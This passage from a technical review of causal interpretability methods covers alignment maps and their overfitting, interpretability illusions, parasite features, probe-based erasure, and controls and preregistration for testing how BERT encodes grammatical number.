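No sentence has these coordinates, so we can choose which activation φ⁻¹ returns for them. The pair identifies both sentences, so we can work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. By the third assumption, some activation leads to that output, and we let φ⁻¹ return it. We do the same for every other pair.

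The full proof must also use each activation at most once. This is always possible, because if one activation leads to an output, so do the uncountably many others in a small region around it. The proof goes through the network layer by layer so that it covers swaps at several layers at once.

In this construction, φ⁻¹ is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. The later layers only turn the activation it returns into an output. A perfect interchange score therefore provides no evidence about how the network solves the task.

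### Training maps on networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but an experimenter has to find one by gradient descent. Sutter and colleagues first tried this on Geiger and colleagues' matching task with two pairs of objects. They trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer until it was more than 99% accurate, and tested three algorithms. One checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Another computes only whether the left pair matches before the final step. The third copies the first object and makes all the comparisons in the final step.

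With linear maps, accuracy on the first two algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. This drop could indicate where the network combines the two comparisons. When the maps were reversible networks ten layers deep, the drop disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The accuracy scores don't show whether the third layer still contained both variables in nonlinear form, or whether the network had already combined them and the flexible map reconstructed them from the remaining information.

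On the third algorithm, all three kinds of map scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because the objects consist of continuous numbers. Sutter and colleagues think the reversible network was too small, since other tests suggested that the layers still identify the first object. Whatever the reason, a map much more flexible than a rotation can still fail to fit an algorithm.

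They then repeated the search on a network with random weights. For the algorithm that checks both pairs, the most flexible maps scored over 80% in the first layer, even though an untrained network doesn't compare objects. That score is the best of five runs, so it somewhat overstates the method's typical performance. As training progressed, simpler maps also began to score well.

The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model has to finish a sentence with the right name. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Here the order is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the first name. Replacing the variable's value with ABAB from another sentence should change the answer to "Kristi".

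Sutter and colleagues intervened in the middle layer of Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet when the map was a reversible network, interchange accuracy was 100% for randomly initialized models of every size. For the two smallest models, accuracy was lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training makes the activations of very small models more alike, and so harder for the map to separate.

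A random model violates the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain these results. The map can still succeed because the later layers receive the activation that φ⁻¹ produces after the swap, so gradient descent only has to find activations that make those random layers output the right name.

The largest model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, including before that step. Maps with one or two layers reached nearly perfect accuracy only later in training. Linear maps did so only once the model had finished training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

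### How much the theorem shows

The lookup table in the proof needs complete information about the network and every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting, and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

The maps for random Pythia models worked on new sentences, so they did more than store training examples. But when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, accuracy was low. We would expect this if the map had learned which activations produce which names. A map that had found the model's own variable for word order should work with any names.

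The theorem also depends on how a successful alignment is defined. Beckers and Halpern, whose work on causal models this framework builds on, require the network to match the algorithm under every possible intervention. The theorem requires a match only for interventions that use values from runs on real inputs. The proof depends on this restriction, which keeps the number of swaps countable and so leaves enough unused activations for the table. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition may therefore exclude some of these trivial alignments, but it is hard to apply because experiments almost always take their values from real runs.

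Geiger, Harding and Icard, drawing on the philosophy of computation, also argue that we should judge claims about what a system computes in connection with generalisation and prediction. Such a condition would count against a map that fits the training sentences but fails on new names.

Another response is to allow only linear maps. A rotation can't choose a separate activation for each pair of sentences, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But this restriction would exclude nonlinear encodings like the one in the small recurrent networks. If we allow nonlinear maps, we have no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

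They were inclined to see the linear results on Pythia as support for linear encoding, because the scores followed the model's performance, but they could not justify this formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which should not happen if a map only exposes what the model already does.

### When a linear swap works for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues had already shown that a swap along a linear direction can have the right effect through the wrong pathway, which they called an interpretability illusion. It requires a disconnected direction, which separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which would affect the output but never varies between inputs. A swap along a direction halfway between them can carry information from the first to the second.

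Three neurons are enough to show how this works. Let x be 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and suppose that the layer computes

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x.

The next layer computes 2h₂ + h₃, and a positive result produces a singular verb. On ordinary inputs, only h₃ affects the verb, because h₂ is always 0 and the next layer doesn't use h₁.

A singular subject gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and a plural one gives (−1, 0, −1). Replacing the singular run's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the plural run's changes it from 1/√2 to −1/√2. This lowers h₁ and h₂ by 1 each, so the activation becomes (0, −1, 1). The next layer then computes −2 + 1 = −1 and chooses a plural verb. The reverse swap also flips the verb, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But the direction doesn't involve h₃, the only neuron that affects the verb on ordinary inputs.

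Wu and colleagues argued in a reply (Geiger co-wrote both papers) that an edit isn't necessarily misleading just because part of it lies in a direction that the next layer ignores. A layer can encode a property along one direction while the next layer uses only part of it. For example, suppose h₁ = h₂ = x and the next layer uses only h₂. The network then encodes number along (1, 1)/√2. A swap along this direction also changes h₁, which the next layer ignores, yet most people would say the swap targets the right encoding. They also suggested that some of the illusions come from how researchers evaluate the edits, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

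The reply is right that an ignored component does not by itself make an edit invalid. In the three-neuron case, however, the swap changes the verb only by giving h₂ a value that it never has on ordinary inputs. The experiment therefore shows that the chosen direction can control the verb, but the network does not normally use that direction to choose it.

We can tell the two examples apart by swapping each neuron separately. In the two-neuron example, swapping h₂ alone changes the verb. In the three-neuron example, swapping h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't, because h₁ has no effect on the next layer and h₂ is 0 in both runs. Swapping along the combined direction changes the verb only because it turns a difference in h₁ into a change in h₂.

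### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that most kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. Its first example is a case where the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, including the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre, well outside the disc.

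If we try enough swaps between natural activations, we eventually create an unnatural one, unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In such a box, every combination of values is natural. Distributed alignment search rotates the coordinates before swapping, but this doesn't help if the natural activations form a disc, because a rotated disc is still a disc. So this method can also create unnatural activations.

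Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods. One edits activations using the difference between two averages, another replaces them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and the third is a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many coordinates to swap. For each method, they measured the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. All three distances were larger than the one they got by comparing natural activations with each other.

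This doesn't mean that the conclusions of those studies are wrong. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,

and the unnatural part has no effect on the result. A change can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the edit makes it unusually large. The danger comes when an edit activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, because that pathway may produce exactly the output that the hypothesis predicts. The unnatural value of h₂ in the three-neuron example does this. An edit could also change how the network would behave in some situation that the experiment doesn't test.

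Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of the alignment map to keep swapped activations closer to natural ones. On a language model with seven billion parameters, the penalty reduced the distance between swapped and natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy, so the swaps' success didn't depend on the part of the distance that was removed. On synthetic tasks, a version of the penalty that targets only causally relevant directions also made swaps work better on inputs unlike the training data. Grant and colleagues present this as a first step, and keeping activations natural doesn't address every way a linear swap can mislead.

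### Parasite features

A swap can produce a natural activation and still connect two variables that the network does not connect. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with grammatical gender. Suppose a neuron g is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and the later layers do not use it. Another neuron n is positive for singular subjects and negative for plural ones, and the later layers use its sign to choose a singular or plural verb. "The man" might have the activation (g, n) = (−1, 1) and "the woman" (1, 1), so both get a singular verb.

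An invertible linear alignment map can use g and g + n as its coordinates. The man then has coordinates (−1, 0) and the woman has (1, 2). Copying the first coordinate from the woman to the man gives (1, 0). Since g is now 1 and g + n is still 0, n has to be −1, and the network chooses a plural verb. Copying it from the man to the woman raises n from 1 to 3, and the verb stays singular. The experiment seems to show that feminine subjects cause plural verbs, although the later layers ignore gender.

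The edited activation for the man is (1, −1), which occurs naturally for "the women", so a check for unnatural activations would not detect the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that controls the output. They say the illusions of Makelov and colleagues are a special case, in which the first direction has no effect on the output.

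We can see why linear maps allow this by writing out a swap of one coordinate:

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w.

The vector r is the row of the map's matrix that computes the swapped coordinate, and w is the corresponding column of the inverse matrix. The edit measures the difference between the two runs along r and moves the activation along w. An invertible linear map only requires that r · w = 1. In the gender example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, −1), so the edit measures the difference in gender but changes both gender and number.

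A rotation is more restrictive because r and w have to be the same. In the example, the best direction is (1, −1)/√2, and the swap moves the man's activation only to (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. But if the network encoded gender more strongly, as −3 and 3, the same direction would move his activation from (−3, 1) to (0, −2), and the verb would become plural.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a general version of this. A linear map can produce a parasite feature if one direction cleanly separates the inputs, another controls the output, and inputs with the same value lie close enough together along the first direction. The last condition ensures that swaps between two masculine subjects, for example, don't change the verb. Rotations need stricter conditions, including that the two groups of inputs be far apart compared with the normal range of values along the direction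 that controls the output.

### Parasites in real language models

In their experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation, then applies an invertible linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates. The experimenter then swaps one of those two coordinates.

They trained such maps on 400 pairs of phrases like "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and tried to make the subject's gender control the number of the verb. In the language model Pythia-1B, the maps did this well across many layers, and better than plain rotations. The table shows the best layer in two other models. Its numbers, calculated from the reported log odds, are the average factor by which a swap increased the odds of the intended verb form over the other.

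| Model | Rotation | Rotation with added linear step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.6 | 17 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 13 | 12 |

English verbs don't agree with gender, so there should be no gender-agreement variable for an intervention to find. A more flexible intervention was more effective than a plain rotation in Qwen but not in GPT-2, where the rotation was already quite effective. Sutter, Yao and colleagues say that rotations may have found parasites in GPT-2, but they did not investigate further.

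A second experiment tested an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. For the two-digit addition task in the benchmark *MIB*, the hypothesis is that a model computes a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which requires a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to produce this change in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. With the added linear step, the swaps worked almost every time.

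The success of the original swap is very weak evidence that Llama has a carry variable that rotations are too restrictive to find. As a test, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps to change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. With the number 3, for example, a swap that removes the carry should turn 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition does this, but at layer 20 the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number they tried.

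They also removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The small drop alone does not prove that the model doesn't use the dimensions the map found, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations of test prompts to many points in the plane of the two dimensions and recorded the model's output. In both the gender and the carry experiments, the two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. All the unedited prompts lay in a region where the intervention had no effect on the output. When the researchers fitted the same kind of map to real subject-verb agreement, however, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural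 verbs, respectively.

The evidence is stronger for gender than for the carry. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English grammar, but carrying is part of addition, so a direction that separates sums with a carry could well be related to one that changes the answer by 10. Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a parasite in terms of causally unrelated directions, and they acknowledge that "causally unrelated" is hard to define precisely inside a neural network.

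Success on new inputs doesn't rule out parasites either. In another experiment, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. Although the test sentences used different nouns and adjectives from the training sentences, swaps between topics still made the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The maps for random Pythia models had failed on new names, but this one worked on new words, even though a sentence's topic doesn't determine its sentiment. A parasite feature can pass a test on new words because it uses a general difference between the inputs, in this case their topic.

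Llama may still have a carry variable, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that it could be nonlinear. If so, finding it would require a more expressive map, which would also make it easier to find a variable that isn't the model's own.

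## How to choose a level and design the experiment

An experimenter who doesn't know how BERT encodes the subject's number can treat each level as a hypothesis and begin with the one that allows the fewest edits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach for interpretability research in general in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that researchers tend to assume a network organises a computation at whatever level their method gave promising results, and they suggest testing the neighbouring levels too. If one neuron responds to plural subjects, for example, the experimenter can check whether the layer still carries the subject's number without it.

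### Deciding what would count as failure

Suppose the experimenter edits BERT's activation at the masked position after layer 8 of 12. A testable hypothesis is that this activation encodes the subject's number in a linear subspace of at most 8 dimensions, and that later layers use this subspace to predict the verb. To test it, the experimenter copies the activation's component in that subspace from a run on "the boys with the key [MASK] the door" into a run on "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The predicted verb should change from "opens" to "open", while the encoding of "keys" should stay plural.

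The limit of 8 dimensions matters because swapping all 768 is also a linear edit. That swap would transfer the subject's number however BERT encodes it, but it would also replace "keys" with "key". The linear hypothesis can therefore fail only if the experimenter limits the size of the subspace and requires the edit not to affect the second noun. For example, the experimenter could reject the hypothesis if no such subspace changes the verb in 80% of held-out sentences with a selectivity of at least 0.8. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the experimenter has to set them before seeing the results.

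Swapping the whole activation is still a useful first test, and it requires no training. If it doesn't change the verb, later layers probably get the subject's number from another position, such as that of the word "boy", and the experimenter should look there before testing any level. If it changes the verb in 90% of sentences, a smaller swap should change it in no more than about 90%. A smaller swap that works where the full one fails is a warning sign, because its effect must come from a combination of values that neither run produced.

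### Which claims an intervention can support

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they require, using Judea Pearl's three-step causal ladder. The lowest step covers associations, such as "a probe can predict the subject's number from layer 8". The middle step covers the effects of interventions, such as "swapping these dimensions changes the verb, on average, in the tested sentences". The highest step covers counterfactuals about a particular case, such as "BERT would have chosen 'open' in this sentence if it had encoded a plural subject". Evidence from one step doesn't support claims on a higher one.

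Some researchers regard counterfactuals as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. With a neural network, part of the verification is easy, because the experimenter can edit the representation, rerun the same sentence and see which verb the model predicts. But the rerun shows only what happens when certain dimensions take certain values. To conclude that BERT would have predicted the same verb with a plural subject, the experimenter also has to show that the edit changed the encoding of the subject's number and nothing else relevant.

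Joshi and colleagues also distinguish between sufficient and necessary causes. A successful swap shows that changing the subspace is sufficient to shift the verb, but not that the subspace is necessary, because another pathway in BERT might have the same effect.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5% of claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure is rough, because language models did most of the classification, and the rates from individual models ranged from 34% to 66%. The figure also depends heavily on how "encodes" is classified. The paper's checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, while the pilot study's codebook places it on the highest step. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the test itself, including the dimensions swapped, the share of verbs that changed and the sentences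 used.

### Comparing probes layer by layer

The next step is to train a linear and a nonlinear probe for the subject's number at every layer. If the nonlinear probe does no better, there is little reason to start with nonlinear edits. Because nonlinear probes memorise more easily, the comparison needs control labels like those of Hewitt and Liang, for example a fixed random label, A or B, for each subject noun.

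In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared linear and nonlinear probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. For English, linear probes predicted inflection (such as singular or plural) with about 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. Probes were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate on real labels than on control labels, and this gap was larger on average for linear probes than for nonlinear ones.

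These results support starting with linear edits, but they don't rule out an additional nonlinear encoding. If a linear probe is 95% accurate, a nonlinear probe can gain at most 5 percentage points on the real labels, but it may gain far more on the control labels by memorising them. Subtracting control accuracy from real accuracy therefore favours the linear probe whenever the property is easy to predict.

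Control labels matter most when the nonlinear probe looks successful. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), for example, used them to check whether nonlinear probes could read an object's colour from six models. It reports that the correct answer was among the probe's ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but the figure for control labels was 88% to 99%, so the high score doesn't show that the probe could read colour. Testing on nouns absent from the training data is a more direct check, because a probe can't have memorised labels for nouns it never received.

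### Moving up one level at a time

The starting level depends on which activations the experimenter edits. Neurons are a sensible starting level for MLP activations, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In this example, the experimenter edits the vectors that BERT passes between layers, so the linear level is a better choice.

At the neuron level, the experimenter ranks the neurons and patches the top n, increasing n until the edit succeeds or reaches a limit. As a control, the experimenter applies a random rotation to the activations, ranks the new coordinates in the same way, and patches the same number of them. If these coordinates work as well as the neurons did, the result gives no reason to prefer the neuron level.

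At the linear level, the experimenter should look for the subspace with more than one method, such as ridge regression and alignment search, because the direction that predicts best may have no causal effect. Moving to nonlinear edits is justified if the full swap changes the verb, the best linear swap fails to meet the criterion, and the same linear search succeeds in another case where it is expected to, such as a different layer.

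Before moving up a level, the experimenter should also consider whether the probe targets the right property. BERT might encode the second noun's number in one direction and whether the two nouns agree in another. A linear probe for the subject's number would then fail for the same reason that a linear probe for disc colour failed on Othello-GPT, even though every variable that BERT uses is linearly encoded.

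If a nonlinear edit still seems necessary, the experimenter should begin with the least flexible map and increase its flexibility gradually. They can then report how much flexibility the result required and give the control networks the same amount.

A rule that stops at the first success misses any second encoding at a higher level. A nonlinear test is therefore worth running even after a linear success, as Hu and colleagues' advice about neighbouring levels suggests.

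### Why deleting one direction does not test necessity

Researchers often judge whether a network needs a property by training a linear probe for it, projecting out the probe's direction, and measuring how much the network's accuracy drops. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that this projection usually leaves the property in place, so researchers can't conclude from a large drop that the network depends on the property, or from no drop that it doesn't.

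Deleting the neuron that a probe reads can leave the same information elsewhere in the layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores the subject's grammatical number in both, as h = (y, y), where y is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones. If a probe reads only the first neuron, the experimenter deletes that neuron, which leaves (0, y). Accuracy then collapses if later layers read only the first neuron, and stays the same if they read only the second. A new probe can still recover y perfectly from the second neuron, so neither result shows what the network would do without information about the subject's number.

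Jiang tested this on five types of small network, including transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running memory as it reads. Each network had four layers and 128 dimensions. There were three tasks. In parity, the network reads 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The other two were tracking how deeply brackets are nested and combining a series of permutations of three objects. Jiang trained four networks for each combination of network type and task, making 60 in total.

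After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, its accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original. Jiang then used INLP to delete directions until no linear probe could beat chance or the search reached its limit of 100 directions for the small networks and 256 for two larger pretrained models. For comparison, Jiang deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

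The table gives some of the results. Losses are shares of the network's above-chance accuracy, averaged over training runs.

| Network and task | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, INLP | Loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Mamba-2, parity | 66 of 128 | 0.52 (0.50) | 97% | 0% |
| Small transformer, brackets | 32 of 128 | – | 83% | 4% |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 of 128 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |
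| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 of 768 | 0.54 (0.50) | 71% | 2% |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 of 768 | 0.42 (0.09) | 92% | 42% |

On parity and permutations, Jiang reports that deleting one direction from the small networks lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the INLP subspace lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations, while deleting random subspaces lowered it by at most 3.9%. An appendix gives much larger single-direction losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The failed refit test doesn't depend on these figures and is enough to show that deleting one direction is a poor test of necessity.

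The large losses from INLP are weaker evidence about how these networks work. Jiang deleted the same property that the network had to give as its answer, and on parity and permutations did so mostly in the last layer. Little computation remains at that point, so a network that has lost all linear information about the answer is unlikely to produce it. For the same reason, an edit at layer 8 in the BERT example is more informative than one at layer 12.

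For 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some INLP runs also reached their limit before the probe fell to chance. Incomplete erasure doesn't weaken the evidence from a large loss, since complete erasure would presumably cause at least as large a loss, but it would weaken the evidence from a null result. In one Mamba network, 23 deletions reduced a new probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network still solved the task. It may have used nonlinear information.

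Jiang's results are also a reason not to use probe accuracy to choose which layer to edit. On the bracket task, a probe on Pythia-160M was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

The experimenter should therefore remove the subject's grammatical number from BERT's activations, train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations, and only then check which verb form BERT predicts. If the new probes still recover the number, the removal has failed, whether or not the predicted verb form changed.

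### Keeping comparisons fair across levels

Researchers should test each level with the same sentences, layer, position, output measure and validation probes. Matching the layer is easy to get wrong. Jiang points out that software for Mamba returns a block's output separately from the running total to which the model adds it. A researcher can easily train a probe on one of these vectors and edit the other without getting an error message.

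The output measure should include something the edit shouldn't change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed the direction that separates text from images in models trained on both. In one model, this lowered accuracy on written navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. Because accuracy rose on logical expressions, general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop on navigation puzzles. For BERT, the experimenter could check that the edit doesn't change the verb's tense.

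Comparing methods at a single strength can also mislead. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured the effects of the same steering vectors on models in ordinary chat and on models working as agents with tools. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the effect was larger in the agent setting at some strengths and smaller at others. For one model, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 3.9 to 0.6. Pinto compared settings, not levels of representation, but comparing a linear edit with a nonlinear edit at a single strength has the same weakness.

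The experimenter should therefore test each method over a wide range of strengths and report the whole curve along with the measured points, because a fitted curve can hide a breakdown. In one of Pinto's cases, the effect rose almost to its maximum and then vanished at a higher strength, where the model's output had become incoherent. In the fitted curves, the agent response appeared at a much higher strength than the chat response, but in the measured points it appeared at a slightly lower one.

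The levels use different units of strength, so it helps to plot completeness against selectivity, with one point for each strength. A reliability score summarises a single point. If the linear curve lies above the nonlinear one everywhere, the linear method is better on this test. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much damage to the second noun the experimenter will accept.

### Controls

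Without controls, an analysis can find effects that aren't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, in which a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends testing every finding against networks or labels that can't contain the supposed mechanism.

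The controls below cover different explanations for a successful edit, so one can't stand in for another.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised network | Repeats the whole search on BERT with random weights | The search produces the effect without anything that BERT learned |
| Shuffled labels | Assigns "singular" and "plural" to the training sentences at random and repeats the search | Fitting noise and choosing the best settings is enough |
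| Unrelated property | Tries to make the subject's gender control the verb's number | The edit connects variables that BERT doesn't connect |
| Random subspaces of equal rank | Edits the same number of random dimensions | Any edit of this size has the effect |
| Held-out inputs | Tests new nouns, verbs and sentence structures | The edit works only on its training examples |
| Validation probes from two levels | Trains linear and nonlinear probes separately from the edit | The edit changes only the form of encoding that one probe reads |

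The random-network control matters most for flexible maps, because they reached perfect interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia models. The shuffled-label control is easier to run, but it doesn't catch parasite features, because shuffling removes the real difference between inputs that those features depend on. The table includes an unrelated property for this reason.

Random subspaces should match the real one in variance as well as in rank, because deleting dimensions along which the activations barely vary does little harm. Jiang made this comparison for single directions and found that removing random directions with similar variance caused almost no loss. The large INLP subspaces were compared only with random subspaces of equal rank. Matching both variance and rank does not show whether the edit also removed a correlated property, such as the number of the second noun, so the experimenter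 still needs to measure selectivity.

Researchers disagree about whether to retrain validation probes after an edit. Canby and colleagues keep them fixed because the network itself is fixed, whereas Jiang retrains them. The choice should depend on the purpose of the edit. Showing that an edit removed a property requires a retrained probe, because a fixed one can miss a second copy of the property. A counterfactual edit aims to give the property a new value in the form the network already uses, so a fixed probe is better. A retrained probe could learn to recognise traces of the edit.

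Probes from two levels are necessary because preventing one type of classifier from detecting a concept often doesn't prevent another type from detecting it, as the kernel experiments on gender showed.

### What each outcome allows the experimenter to conclude

The table assumes that the full swap changes the verb, so that the activation at the masked position does carry the relevant information.

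| Outcome | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Linear removal doesn't change the verb, but a new probe still recovers the number | None about whether BERT uses the number, because the removal failed |
| Linear removal doesn't change the verb, and no new linear probe recovers the number | BERT doesn't need the linear encoding at this position. It may use a nonlinear one, or get the number from elsewhere |
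| A linear swap changes the verb and spares the second noun, and the controls fail | This subspace can control the verb, which supports a linear encoding but doesn't show that it is the only one |
| Linear swaps fail, a nonlinear swap works, and the controls work too | None about the encoding, because the map may produce the effect by itself |
| Linear swaps fail although the search works elsewhere, a nonlinear swap works, and the controls fail | Evidence for a nonlinear encoding, limited to the type of map and the sentences tested |
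| Edits at two levels have the same effects, sentence by sentence, and the controls fail at both | Stronger evidence that the edits reach an encoding that BERT uses |
| No edit smaller than the full swap works | The encoding is unknown. The searches may have been too weak |

Researchers are most likely to overstate the second row, since linear removal can leave a nonlinear encoding in place or even create one. To argue that BERT doesn't use the subject's number at this position at all, the experimenter would also have to show that nonlinear probes fail to recover it here and in later layers. Even then, a more powerful probe might succeed.

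Agreement between levels is stronger evidence when the methods could have given different results. Every linear edit is also a nonlinear edit, so a flexible map that starts from a successful rotation will succeed almost automatically. It is better to find the edits independently, for example by patching ranked neurons and by running alignment search, and then compare their effects on each sentence. If each edit changes the verb in 85% of sentences but they fail on different ones, they probably don't act on the same encoding. Agreement can still be misleading if both methods rely on the same correlation in the data, so the unrelated-property control applies here too.

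### Cost and the risk of picking the best result

Most of these checks take little compute. Retraining a probe takes one more fit, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffled labels, random rotations and the randomisation of single blocks require no retraining of the network. Twenty random repetitions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest p-value they can give is 1/21, or about 0.048. Training alignment maps takes the most compute, especially if the experimenter repeats it for every control. Experimenters can reasonably save compute by running the full set of controls only on the layer and level they intend to report.

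A more serious objection is that trying several levels gives the experimenter more chances to find a result by luck. Testing three levels, 12 layers and 10 intervention strengths in every combination takes 360 tests. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the experimenter could expect 18 false positives from a network with nothing to find. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns about the same problem in studies that use AI agents as participants, where researchers can vary models, prompts and settings until they get the result they want.

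Trying the levels in a fixed order, with stated tests for moving up, leaves the experimenter much less room for choice. Sticking to one level isn't a solution, because it hides the assumption that the level is correct. Once the order and tests are fixed, the experimenter can choose all settings on one set of sentences and report the results on another. Zhang and colleagues did this for the strength of their edits, choosing it on 125 examples and testing it on another 125, and the effects held up.

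The control also has to go through the same selection as the real result. An experimenter who reports the best of 360 tests on BERT should compare it with the best of the same 360 tests on each random network or set of shuffled labels. Comparing BERT's best result with an average control would make noise look like a real effect.

Writing the predictions down in advance makes the process easier to check. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, stored its measures, thresholds and predictions in a dated public record before the relevant data existed or anyone had read them. It lists each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and reports that two of the seven results it had named in advance as refutations occurred. Pinto also published a registered forecast that had failed. The "unscoreable" category is especially useful for causal probing.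 If the linear search fails on BERT and also fails in the cases where it should succeed, the experimenter can record that the test didn't work, instead of treating the failure on BERT as evidence against linear encoding.

Preregistration suits the final test better than the early search, when the experimenter may not yet know which layers or variables matter. It also works less well at the nonlinear level, because after a linear test fails, the experimenter can always think of another map to try. The number of maps tried is therefore as important to report at this level as the score of the one that worked.
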